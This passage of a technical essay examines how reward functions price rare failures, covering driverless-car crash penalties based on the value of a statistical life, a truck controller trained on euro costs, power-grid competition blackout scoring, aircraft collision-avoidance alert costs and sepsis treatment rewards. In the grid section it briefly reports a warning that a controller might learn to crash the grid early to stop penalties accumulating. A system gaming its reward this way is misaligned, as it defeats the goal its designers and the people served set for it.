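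| 30 km/h | 1.5% | $0.2 million | 1 | 1 |
| 50 km/h | 8.3% | $1.1 million | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 80 km/h | 57% | $7.9 million | 39 | 7.1 |

In an unavoidable crash, the squared rule gives a controller less incentive to brake from 80 to 50 km/h than a penalty based on the injury data would. It also gives the same penalty for hitting a person as for hitting a wall. A weakness of the injury curve is that it still gives a 0.1% chance of death at zero speed, which would set a penalty of nearly $14,000 for touching a pedestrian while stationary.

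Both of these penalties apply after a collision. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, also penalize danger before anything has happened, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The probability depends on the time left until impact if nobody changes course. It is zero above 1.5 seconds and rises to 1 as the time runs out:

P = (1 − time to collision / 1.5)²

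This rewards the controller for leaving a margin, and it gives feedback on every close call instead of only on the rare crash. But while the formula's shape is plausible, its value is not a measured crash frequency, so multiplying it by a loss in dollars would not give a true expected loss.

A bigger problem is that Lian's team measures harm by the controlled car's change in velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car drives at 10 m/s into an identical parked car. It loses 5 m/s. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian instead, it loses only about 0.5 m/s, so the formula counts hitting the pedestrian as about a tenth as harmful. The method partly corrects for this by giving cyclists and pedestrians higher priority in a separate set of safety limits. A penalty based on economic losses would need to include harm to people outside the car in the harm term itself.

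The reward also includes a fixed penalty of 100 for a collision. Penalizing either expected harm or actual harm is defensible, but penalizing both counts the same loss twice. If the controller acts at the simulator's 20 steps a second, a steady approach to the parked car in the example adds up to a risk penalty of about 250 over the last second and a half. A car that swerved away at the last instant would incur almost all of that penalty and avoid only the final 100.

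### From dollars to rewards

Once every outcome has a price, one dollar can equal one unit of reward. The example below uses the 2024 prices for a 10 km trip that takes 15 minutes with one passenger. It assumes that the car gets 30 miles per gallon and that reaching the destination is worth $14 to the passenger.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passenger arrives | +14 |
| Each second of travel | −0.0061 |
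| Each kilometre, fuel | −0.09 |
| Each kilometre, other running costs | −0.25 |
| Each death | −13,700,000 |

A safe trip returns about $5 after subtracting $5.45 for time, $0.91 for fuel and $2.54 for other running costs. Including injuries and property damage would add more cost terms.

A neural network may learn badly from numbers that differ this much in size. Dividing every reward by 100,000 reduces the penalty for a death to 137, but preventing one death is still worth as much as saving one traveller about 2.3 billion seconds of delay.

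Economic discount rates also don't justify the heavy discounting that many driving systems use in training. The department discounts future costs and benefits at 7% a year, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9999999998 over a tenth of a second. CIRL uses 0.9.

The department makes the same kind of trade-off in its own work. In one of its teaching examples, seven people have died at a railway crossing in ten years, and 1,000 cars a day wait there for two minutes each. At $13.7 million a death, preventing the deaths is worth $9.59 million a year. The time saved, at $21.80 an hour for 1.52 people per car, is worth $403,155 a year. Because both values are in dollars, an engineer can add them and compare the total with the cost of a bridge.

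### Counting each loss once

Prices taken from different sources tend to overlap. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repairs, so a dented bumper would be counted under both. Neither penalty can be dropped, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car itself, then removing the last part because the repair penalty already covers it.

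Insurance creates the same overlap. Caltrans lists a federal running cost of $1.23 a mile for commercial trucks, which includes fuel, repairs and insurance. Premiums are largely advance payments for future crashes, so a designer who charges a truck this amount per mile and then adds a full crash penalty counts part of the crash cost twice. Adding a separate fuel term would also count fuel twice.

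Basing the value of arriving on taxi fares can also count some of the passengers' time twice, because they consider the length of the ride when deciding what to pay. The $14 in the example has to be the value of being at the destination before subtracting the value of the time it takes to get there. Fines for breaking the law can also overlap with the collision penalty if the designer sets them to reflect the danger that the offence creates.

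The department's grant rules address many cases of double counting. Applicants may count the fall in pedestrian crashes from a new crossing, or use a standard value for the crossing that includes people's sense of safety, but not both. They also may not add a rise in nearby house prices to the benefits that caused it. Counting a fall in a taxi company's share price after a crash would be a similar mistake in a reward function, to the extent that the fall reflects claims and lost fares already on the list.

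### Whose losses count

The largest choice is whose losses to include. There are three natural accounts:

- The *operator's account* includes only the private loss, such as the insurance deductible, which is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays.
- The *operator-and-insurer account* adds everything the insurer pays for repairs and to injured people.
- The *society account* adds the external losses that nobody compensates, including most of the value of lost life and health.

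In an invented example, a driverless car kills a pedestrian and needs $20,000 of repairs. The operator pays the $5,000 deductible, and the insurer pays the other $15,000 and a $1 million settlement to the family. The last column uses the $5 trip of 10 km.

| Account | Penalty | Distance per fatal crash at which driving breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $5,000 | 10,000 km |
| Operator and insurer | $1.02 million | 2 million km |
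| Society | $13.72 million | 27 million km |

The settlement cancels out in the society account because it is a *transfer*, in which the family gains what the insurer loses. The pedestrian's death still counts as a loss of $13.7 million. Fares and fuel taxes are also transfers, so they should cancel out when the account covers everyone.

The operator's account is the easiest to fill in, since a company can take the numbers from its own books, and one group of researchers has trained a simulated truck on costs that include a deductible. But this account treats killing someone as no worse than wrecking a few parked cars. The operator would actually lose more than the deductible, through higher premiums, damage to its reputation and perhaps the loss of its licence. A large company that insures itself would pay the whole claim. Including these losses brings the operator's account closer to the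 operator-and-insurer account, though even that includes less than a tenth of the losses in the society account here.

NHTSA estimates that people not directly involved in a crash pay about three-quarters of its economic cost, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion. Knox and colleagues propose counting net profit across everyone with a stake in the trip, which amounts to the society account. Of the three accounts, only this one doesn't reward a controller for shifting harm onto strangers.

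### What insurance claims can add

Insurers have better records of minor crashes than the police do, because people claim for damage that they never report to an officer. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless taxis with claims against human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, the driverless taxis had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Ordinary human drivers in the same areas would have had about 78 and 26 over that distance.

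Claims like these can supply figures for the operator-and-insurer account. If the average payment were $6,000 for property damage and $30,000 for an injury, the 11 claims would cost $114,000 in total, or just under three cents for every 10 km. At $21.80 an hour, a controller trained on that account would add less than five seconds of delay per trip to eliminate all remaining claims. These payment amounts are invented, but even amounts ten times as large would justify less than a minute of delay per trip.

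Two injury claims are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The number of claims measures how often the cars crash, but the penalty depends on how much each crash costs. The distance is also too short to compare death rates. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about a third of a death over 41 million km, so a fleet could record none and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

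### What the dollar penalty accepts

A designer who has money values for both death and time can work out how cautiously the controller should drive. Removing a one-in-100-million chance of death is worth one hundred-millionth of the VSL. With a VSL of $13.7 million, that is 13.7 cents, or 23 seconds of one passenger's time. The break-even distance is the VSL divided by the $5 value of a safe trip, times 10 km.

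| | 2020 VSL, $20 an hour | 2024 VSL, $21.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Delay worth accepting to remove a 1-in-100-million chance of death | 21 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Distance per death at which a $5, 10 km trip breaks even | 23 million km | 27 million km |

The 2025 VSL of $14.2 million is newer, but pairing it with a 2024 value of time would mix prices from different years. Such details barely affect the results. For example, assuming 1.52 people in the car reduces the delay to 15 seconds. Doubling the value of the trip would matter more because it would halve the break-even distance.

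According to NHTSA, the United States had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023, or one every 128 million km. A car at the break-even point would kill people almost five times as often. That break-even point is far stricter than that of any reward function in the survey by Knox and colleagues, the best of which broke even at one collision per kilometre, but it would still allow a car that no regulator would want on the road.

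The break-even calculation is weak because it compares driving with leaving the car parked, in which case the passenger never arrives and loses the entire $5. In practice, most passengers would still make the trip with a human driver. At the human death rate, deaths cost an expected $1.07 per 10 km trip, so the human-driven trip is worth $3.93. A driverless trip at the break-even point is worth nothing, so replacing the human driver with that car would lose $3.93 a trip.

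A designer can fix the test by changing the return for staying parked in the indifference-point formula to $3.93, the value of the trip with a human driver. The driverless car then has to cover 128 million km per death, the same as the human average. That average includes drunk drivers and motorcyclists, so matching a sober driver in a modern car would take more km per death.

Under this arithmetic, the acceptable death rate equals that of human drivers only if being driven and driving oneself are otherwise equally valuable. If people would pay $1 more to be driven than to drive themselves, nearly twice that death rate would be acceptable.

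The parked car is a weak comparison, but counting only deaths makes it look weaker than it is. NHTSA's comprehensive total for crash costs in 2019, divided by the roughly 3.26 trillion miles Americans drove that year, is about $2.60 per 10 km. If a driverless car's injuries and damage rose in proportion to its deaths, a $5 trip would break even at about twice the human level of harm, rather than the five times calculated from deaths alone.

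Once the car is moving, the same prices determine how much it slows down. At human drivers' death rate, eliminating the $1.07 of expected loss would justify adding almost three minutes to a 10 km trip. A controller that could halve the risk by adding 30 seconds would earn a higher return by doing so, even if it were already as safe as the average human driver.

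## A truck controller trained on costs in euros

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained a controller on the operator's account, the narrowest of the three. They gave a simulated truck a reward in euros for completing a trip and charged it for energy, the driver's time and accidents. The truck trained on unaltered prices crawled along the highway and rarely arrived. It drove well only after they multiplied the revenue from a trip by 36.

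### The truck and the road

The 40-tonne truck has to cover 2.2 km of highway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. It shares the road with 15 cars, which start in random positions and drive at 15 to 35 m/s. The truck's top speed is 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. A trip ends when the truck arrives, collides, leaves the road or has made 500 decisions (a little over eight minutes at one decision per second).

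The learned policy chooses among eight actions: setting the gap to the vehicle ahead at one, two or three seconds, raising or lowering the target speed by 1 m/s, changing nothing, or moving one lane to the left or right. A standard car-following formula then calculates the acceleration, so the policy doesn't operate the accelerator or the brakes itself.

This arrangement had already worked well under an earlier reward that was set by hand, not in euros. That reward favored speed and arrival and subtracted 10 for a collision. A policy that controlled the speed directly crashed or left the road on 29.4% of trips. A policy that left the acceleration to the formula crashed or left the road on only 1.6% and arrived on 97.8%.

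### The price list

The reward for each step, in euros, is

reward = 2.78 × arrival − 0.50 × kWh used − 0.0139 × seconds − 1,000 × (collision + near collision + leaving the road) − 0.10 × lane change

Each event counts as 1 if it happens during the step and 0 if it doesn't. The 0.0139 euros a second is the driver's cost of 50 euros an hour, converted to seconds. The energy used depends on the force needed to accelerate the truck and to overcome air and rolling resistance.

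Pathare and colleagues based the revenue of 2.78 euros on the cost of an ideal trip, not on a market freight rate. At a steady 22 m/s, the trip takes 100 seconds. The driver costs 1.39 euros and the 1.85 kWh of electricity costs 0.925 euros, for a total of 2.315 euros. A 20% profit adds about 0.465 euros.

The 1,000 euros is the average insurance deductible, so it is a private loss. It is the same for a scraped bumper as for a death. At 50 euros an hour, it equals 20 hours of the driver's time.

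The reward also subtracts 1,000 euros for a near collision, although a near collision would normally produce no insurance claim. This charge and the 0.10 charge for a lane change are both shaping rewards. For some later experiments, the researchers removed the lane-change charge so that the reward would contain only actual costs and revenue, but they kept the near-collision charge.

The reward also has no terms for late deliveries, wear or maintenance. *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), a thesis on the same project, counts all three among the costs of running a truck.

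### Crawling at the real prices

The researchers trained the truck controller with the revenue at its real value and at two multiples of it, and kept the accident penalties at 1,000 euros.

| | Revenue × 1 | Revenue × 10 | Revenue × 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 3.6% | 1% | 98.8% |
| Ran out of time | 93.4% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| Crashed or left the road | 3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Average speed | 2.39 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 18.24 m/s |
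| Energy and driver, per trip | €6.88 | €6.91 | €3.58 |

With revenue set to its real value, the truck moved at about jogging pace. Multiplying the revenue by ten made it even slower. At 36 times the real revenue, the truck drove normally, and its energy and driver costs were lower than with SUMO's built-in driving rules, which cost 3.85 euros a trip in the same traffic.

### Scoring the policies at the real prices

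Pathare and colleagues don't give a break-even crash rate, but their prices imply one. At a profit of 0.465 euros a trip, the truck needs about 2,150 safe trips, or about 4,700 km, to pay for one 1,000-euro crash. That is much stricter than LeTS-Drive's one crash per kilometre, but a truck that only broke even would still crash at about 24 times the police-reported rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17.

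The best policy in the table crashed or left the road once in 125 trips, about 17 times the break-even rate. The next table, also calculated from the published figures, shows the results for this policy and the crawling policy in unweighted euros per trip.

| | Trained on revenue × 1 | Trained on revenue × 36 | Truck stays at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.10 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Energy and driver | −6.88 | −3.58 | 0 |
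| Crashes and leaving the road | −30.00 | −8.00 | 0 |
| Total | about −37 | about −9 | 0 |

These totals leave out the charges for near collisions because the study doesn't report how often they happened. The crash rates are also rough. If the researchers tested each policy on 500 trips, as they did in an earlier experiment, the rates of 3% and 0.8% represent 15 and 4 crashes. That would be too few trips to show whether a truck crashes less than once in 2,150 trips.

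The weighted policy would lose money even if it never crashed, because energy and the driver cost more than the 2.78 euros of revenue. The researchers had based the revenue on a truck that never has to slow down for traffic. SUMO's built-in driver would lose about a euro a trip for the same reason, so the operator would be better off declining the job at these prices.

### Why this was a training failure

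Training on the real prices did not find the best policy for them, because the policy trained on inflated revenue lost 28 euros less per trip at those same prices. The crawling truck also did worse than a truck that stood on the highway until time ran out, which would cost 6.94 euros in driver's time if nobody ran into it.

The weighted policy might not score higher than the crawling one under the reward as written, which includes charges for near collisions. If it had 28 more near collisions per 1,000 trips, the charges would cancel its advantage. The comparison of real costs wouldn't change, since a near collision normally costs the operator nothing.

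In *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) blame the relative sizes of the rewards. The profit on an ideal trip is so small that the truck has trouble learning to reach its destination. With penalties of 1,000 euros, it may learn to avoid accidents by driving very slowly and to ignore the destination.

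Discounting probably made this worse. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision, which reduces revenue 100 seconds away to about 37% of its value. The running costs are spread along the trip, so they keep about 63% of their value. After discounting, even the ideal trip returns −0.44 euros. Standing still returns −1.38 euros, so driving safely is better by only 0.94 euros, while a crash halfway through the trip lowers the return by about 600 euros.

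### Two other remedies

The researchers also tried curriculum learning, which trains a controller on an easier version of the task first. The first stage included only the accident penalties and the driver's cost, the second added the energy cost, and the third added the revenue. The average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s once the energy cost was included, and after the third stage the truck reached its destination on only 7% of trips.

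Normalisation worked better. The researchers divided the energy and driver costs at each step by the distance the truck had just covered, which makes slow driving relatively expensive.

| Training on the real revenue | Reached the target | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Curriculum only | 7.15% | 9.6% |
| Normalisation only | 73.25% | 3.5% |
| Both | 73.5% | 2.9% |

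The first row differs from the earlier result for real revenue because Pathare and colleagues removed the lane-change charge and averaged over five trained models. They concluded that the curriculum had no particular advantage.

Normalised costs are no longer in euros. At a steady 22 m/s, dividing by distance reduces the cost of the ideal trip from 2.315 to about 0.11, so the truck's reward for completing it rises from 0.465 to about 2.67, which strengthens the incentive to arrive. But a policy that crashes on 3.5% of trips still loses about 37 euros a trip at the real prices, the same as the crawling truck in the first experiment.

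### What the weights did to accepted risk

The journal version uses different weights from the 2024 version. It multiplies revenue by 20 and cuts the accident penalties by a factor of ten, to 100 euros. The truck then arrived on 99.2% of trips and crashed or left the road on 0.8%.

These weights also change the indifference point. The simulated truck can't refuse a trip, so the table below compares driving with standing still on the highway for 500 seconds. The comparison leaves out near collisions and lane changes.

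| Reward function | Safe trips per crash at the indifference point | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real prices | 134 | 296 km |
| Revenue × 36 | 9.5 | 22 km |
| Revenue × 20, penalties × 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 km |

With the journal version's weights, a truck that crashed on nearly two trips in five would score as well as one that stood still. The trained truck crashed far less often. But the researchers had again adjusted the reward until it drove, so the reward no longer measured the operator's costs.

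Even a truck that learned perfectly from the original reward would treat killing someone as a 1,000-euro loss. Adding other people's losses to the penalty would fix that, but it would also make training harder, because the penalty is already about 2,150 times the profit on an ideal trip and would grow while the profit stayed the same.

### Separate scores for safety, time and energy

The group has since stopped adding everything into one reward. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) call the manual tuning of weights in the earlier study tedious and difficult. Their new controller keeps three scores, all in euros. The safety score combines the revenue with the collision penalty, and the other two record the driver's cost and the energy cost. An operator chooses each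 score's weight, and the policy adjusts without retraining.

The trips are now 3 km long and earn 4.41 euros. The collision penalty is still the 1,000-euro deductible, but there are no longer charges for near collisions or for leaving the road. A fixed rule blocks any lane change that would take the truck off the road or leave too small a gap to another vehicle. When the researchers removed the rule, they found fewer policies that avoided collisions.

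They tested 500 combinations of weights on five trips each and kept only the policies that had no collisions. Among these, the cheapest policy that completed the trip cost about 0.0012 euros per metre in empty, medium and heavy traffic. That matches the calculated optimum of 3.68 euros for the whole trip, so a truck that never crashes can now make a profit. Five trips are a weak test of safety, though, because a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing all five without a collision.

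With equal weights, the profit on the best possible trip is 0.73 euros, and driving breaks even at one crash in about 1,370 trips, or 4,100 km. A higher weight on safety makes driving worthwhile at a higher crash rate. The revenue is part of the safety score, so it rises with the collision penalty, while energy and the driver's time count for less. One collision always cancels the revenue from about 227 trips, so the break-even point moves from one crash in 1,370 trips towards one in 227. Once the truck is on the road, the higher weight does justify more delay to avoid a collision.

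## Failure costs in power grids, aircraft and medicine

The truck's 1,000-euro accident penalty came from an existing price, the average insurance deductible. Designers in other fields also have to put a number on rare, severe failures. Economists regularly estimate the cost of power cuts, but the main competitions for learned grid controllers don't use their estimates. For aircraft collision avoidance and sepsis treatment, designers have chosen weights that aren't measured in money.

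### What a power cut costs

The *value of lost load* is the loss to customers for each unit of electricity they want but don't receive. It is usually stated per megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly what an American home uses in a month. Regulators and electricity companies use the value to decide how much to spend on preventing power cuts, much as transport departments use the VSL for road safety.

Customers rarely buy reliability separately from electricity, so researchers mostly ask them what reliability is worth. The consultancy Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed customers of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Each person considered eight hypothetical power cuts, which differed in season, starting time, length, and whether there was a warning. Households said what they would pay to avoid a cut, and businesses estimated what it would cost them. Brattle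 then divided these amounts by the electricity that customers would have used.

| Length of power cut | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 |

*Value of lost load per MWh, in 2024 dollars.*

The value of lost load per MWh is about 170 times as high for small businesses as for households because small businesses use so little electricity. A shop that normally uses 3 kilowatt-hours an hour and loses an unexceptional $2,000 of trade in an hour-long outage has a value of lost load of about $667,000 per MWh. Brattle gives the same explanation for its figure, which is at the high end of the research.

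The average also depends on which customers it covers. Some large factories connect directly to the high-voltage network, and operators cut them off less often than other customers. Leaving them out raises the one-hour average from $35,685 to $61,394. Texas regulators had been using an interim value of $25,000, which they took from a model built on surveys done elsewhere. A designer could defend any of these three values for the same grid.

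Only 3% of the households invited in the competitive parts of the Texas market completed the survey, so the results could be biased if people who answer emails about power cuts care about them more or less than everyone else. Brattle received more responses than it had aimed for, but a large sample doesn't remove this kind of bias.

CaPPRe and Synergies Economic Consulting (2024) used similar methods in Australia. They combined direct questions about what people would pay with choice experiments, in which researchers infer the value from the options people pick. They kept the method of the previous survey, from 2019, so that a change in the result would reflect a change in customers' views.

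NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* put the value at £23,271 per MWh, almost the same as a 2011 study's estimate of £23,575, adjusted to today's prices. The estimates are close partly by coincidence. People now want less compensation for a short power cut, perhaps because they have battery-powered devices, but they also use less electricity, so the compensation per MWh has hardly changed.

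NERA also found that customers mind a power cut more in winter than in summer, but they use so much more electricity in winter that the value per MWh is lower. A controller that used these values would therefore spend less to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of supply in winter. NERA suggests that it may be time to stop quoting the value per MWh.

If a controller used a separate value for each type of customer, as in the Texas figures, it would always cut off households before small businesses. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a controller with a value for each neighbourhood would tend to cut off poorer ones first. An average over all customers avoids this, but it treats a hospital and a car park alike.

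Grid operators already use optimization to decide how much each power station should produce, and that calculation can include the value of lost load. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) models a grid whose operator makes this decision every five minutes. The model can cut off some demand if necessary, which it prices at a value of lost load. It separately charges $65 per MWh for having too little capacity ready to increase production, a price based on an existing charge for running short of reserves. The $65 price is about 1/550 of the one-hour value of lost load in Texas, which makes sense because a shortage of reserves harms nobody unless something else goes wrong.

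### How the grid competitions score a blackout

Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants write software that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps, usually for a week at a time. The software can reroute electricity by switching connections, which costs almost nothing, or pay power stations to change their output. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its load shifts to other lines, which can then fail in turn and cause a blackout. The run ends as soon as any demand goes unmet.

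*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, in which entrants earned points at each step for keeping spare capacity on the lines. A blackout reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero, regardless of its economic cost.

The organisers switched to money in 2020. Under the rules on CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) page, the operator pays the market price for electricity lost as heat in the lines. Asking power stations to change their output costs twice the market price for each unit moved. After a blackout, the cost at each step until the end of the scenario is

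blackout cost = demand not supplied × electricity price × β

The rules specify only that β is greater than 1. According to the rules, a real blackout would end sooner and do wider economic damage, but the formula includes neither effect. The rules also link to a blackout cost simulator.

The scoring program has no β. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* multiplies unmet demand by the running cost of the most expensive power station on the grid, but it adds up the demand in megawatts at each five-minute step without converting it to megawatt-hours. One megawatt of unmet demand for an hour therefore counts as 12 units instead of one. The companion program for operating costs, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore*, does make the conversion, so the difference has the same effect as setting β to 12. It could be an oversight or a deliberate stand-in for β.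 The operating-cost program contains a reminder to convert the units, but no comment in the scoring program explains why it skips the conversion.

The organisers then rescale the costs so that an immediate blackout scores −100, a controller that never acts scores 0, and keeping the grid running to the end scores 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing losses. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that entrants could train on any reward they liked. The blackout cost was therefore used to pick the winner, but it was not necessarily the penalty any controller learned from.

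The 2021 competition added a penalty for failing to warn a human operator. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, weighted the alarm score at 30% of the total and the operating cost at 70%. A controller that avoids a blackout gets an alarm score of 100. One that has a blackout without a valid warning gets −200. One that has a blackout but warned of trouble in the right part of the grid exactly 35 minutes ahead also gets 100.

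An unwarned blackout therefore reduces the total score by 90 points more than one with a perfect warning. Warnings given less than ten minutes ahead are too late to count, and those given more than an hour ahead are too vague. To discourage constant alarms, each alarm uses one unit of the operator's attention budget, which holds at most three units and recovers at 1.5 a day. The organisers chose these values to encourage useful warnings, and did not derive the −200 from the losses a warning could prevent.

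*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) describes the blackout cost for 2022 as the remaining demand multiplied by the current electricity price, with no β. According to the paper, this cost still exceeds operating costs by so much that a controller that finishes a scenario always beats one that doesn't. That makes it good enough for ranking finished runs, but not necessarily the right price for deciding how much to spend on reducing a small risk of a blackout.

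In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained a controller for a small grid of five substations without an explicit blackout penalty. Their reward formula has the price of electricity in both the numerator and the denominator, so the price cancels out and leaves the share of generated power that reaches customers, which is at most 1 per step. A blackout ends the run and forfeits the rewards for the remaining steps. Halfway through one of their three-day training runs of 864 steps, that is a loss of up to 432 in reward, before discounting.

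They deliberately kept the reward positive. They warn that if most steps brought penalties, the controller might learn to crash the grid early to stop them from accumulating, just as a car penalized for waiting might drive into an obstacle.

Anguiano-Batanero's team also points out that the simulator doesn't account for the value of lost load. Because any unmet demand ends the run, a controller can't cut off one district for an hour to save the rest of the grid. A small deliberate power cut has the same immediate consequence as a total collapse, so the controller never learns when a small cut is worth accepting to avoid a collapse.

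### One blackout in money

Suppose a grid supplying 1,000 megawatts goes down for 16 hours, so customers miss 16,000 MWh. Assume that electricity costs $50 per MWh, the most expensive power station costs the same to run, and the customers resemble those in Texas. Under the competition's rules, moving 100 megawatts of production between power stations for an hour costs $10,000. The last column shows how much the move would have to reduce the chance of this blackout to justify that cost.

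| Pricing method | Cost per MWh | Cost of the blackout | Reduction in risk worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 competition rules | $50 | $0.8 million | 1 in 80 |
| 2020 scoring program | $600 | $9.6 million | 1 in 960 |
| Texas value of lost load, 16 hours | $13,581 | $217 million | 1 in 21,700 |

A controller trained on the electricity price would not spend $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of the blackout, even though this would save customers an expected $217,000. β would have to be about 270 to match the Texas survey, and about 710 for a one-hour blackout.

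The competitions partly make up for this by treating the blackout as lasting until the end of the scenario. If the grid fails at the start of the week, the cost under the 2022 rules is 168 hours of missing electricity, or $8.4 million. If it fails at the start of the last day, the cost is only $1.2 million, even though the accident could be the same. A controller trained on these costs would therefore have less and less incentive to avoid a blackout as the week went on.

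The value per MWh for a one-hour cut also overstates the cost of a long one. ERCOT recommended about $35,000 per MWh for planning. Applying that value to all 16 hours would put the cost of the blackout at $560 million, more than two and a half times the loss that customers reported for a cut of that length.

### Near collisions and unnecessary alerts

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when another aircraft is getting too close and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X, the successor to the current standard, TCAS, chooses its advice by comparing costs. It solves the same mathematical problem as reinforcement learning and needs the same kind of penalty, although it doesn't learn by flying as a car might learn by driving.

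*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how such a system works. Designers first model how two aircraft are likely to move after each piece of advice the system could give. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards in time to calculate the expected penalty for every option in every situation, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and selects the option with the lowest expected penalty.

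The failure with the large penalty is a *near mid-air collision*, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The trade-off is between preventing these failures and avoiding unnecessary alerts. The system can issue 16 different advisories, but *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that it issues one only when it identifies a potential collision, to avoid distracting the pilot.

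The ratio between the two costs determines how readily the system alerts. Ignoring later changes to the advice, an alert is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of a near collision > cost of an alert / cost of a near collision

For example, with hypothetical penalties of 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert, the system would issue an alert whenever doing so reduced the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001.

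To tune the costs, designers choose a set of them, compute the table, run it through many simulated encounters, and count the near collisions and alerts. Repeating this for every possible set of costs would take too long, so they use a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation that predicts how changing the costs will affect the results. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) addresses the same tuning problem for a system that does use reinforcement learning.

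This resembles the trial and error behind driving rewards, where designers often adjusted the penalty until the car moved. Aircraft designers, however, adjust it until the system does well on two measures that people outside the project also care about. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X was safer overall than TCAS and, in one large set of encounters, alerted 52% fewer aircraft (121,267 compared with 252,656). The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

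Neither measure is in money, and using money probably would not have helped. Suppose one near collision in ten became a real one and killed 300 people. With a VSL of $13.7 million, the average loss from a near collision would be $411 million. If an unnecessary alert cost an airline $1,000 in fuel and delay, the system should alert whenever doing so would cut the chance of a near collision by more than one in 411,000. Pilots would then hear many unnecessary alerts and might stop obeying them, which would make collisions more likely.

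Much of the harm from an unnecessary alert comes later, when a pilot hesitates over a real one. This harm has no market price and grows with the number of alerts the pilot has already heard, so a fixed penalty per alert can only approximate it. Simulation can help find a good ratio of penalties, but only if the simulated pilots respond to false alarms as real pilots do.

### Survival and death in sepsis treatment

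Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have tried to learn better doses from hospital records by modeling each patient's stay as one run of a reinforcement learning task.

The terminal reward, given at the end of the stay, varies from study to study. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) lists other studies that use +1 and −1, or only a penalty for death. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a study that gives 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days.

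The choice among these numbers makes no difference if there is no discounting and no other reward to trade against survival. A policy that maximises the chance of survival then gets the highest expected return whether survival is worth 1, 15 or 100. Discounting changes this slightly, because a controller penalised only for death gains by postponing a death even if it can't prevent it, and one rewarded only for survival gains by discharging the patient sooner.

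Many of the studies weigh survival against smaller rewards for signs of improvement, which the researchers add because death or discharge comes only after a long series of decisions. The 2017 study bases these rewards on the SOFA score, a 0-to-24 measure of organ failure, and on blood lactate, which rises when cells lack oxygen. Its designers kept these rewards small so that they wouldn't outweigh the terminal reward, and capped the one for lactate. They give no such reason for choosing 15 in particular.

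*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses both the ±15 and the smaller coefficients from the earlier work. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses ±25 and coefficients selected after trying several.

| | 2017 rewards, as reused in 2024 | 2022 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Survival / death | +15 / −15 | +25 / −25 |
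| Each one-point rise in SOFA | −0.125 | −1 |
| Largest penalty for a rise in lactate | −2 | −2 |
| Extra risk of death worth accepting to avoid a one-point rise in SOFA | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

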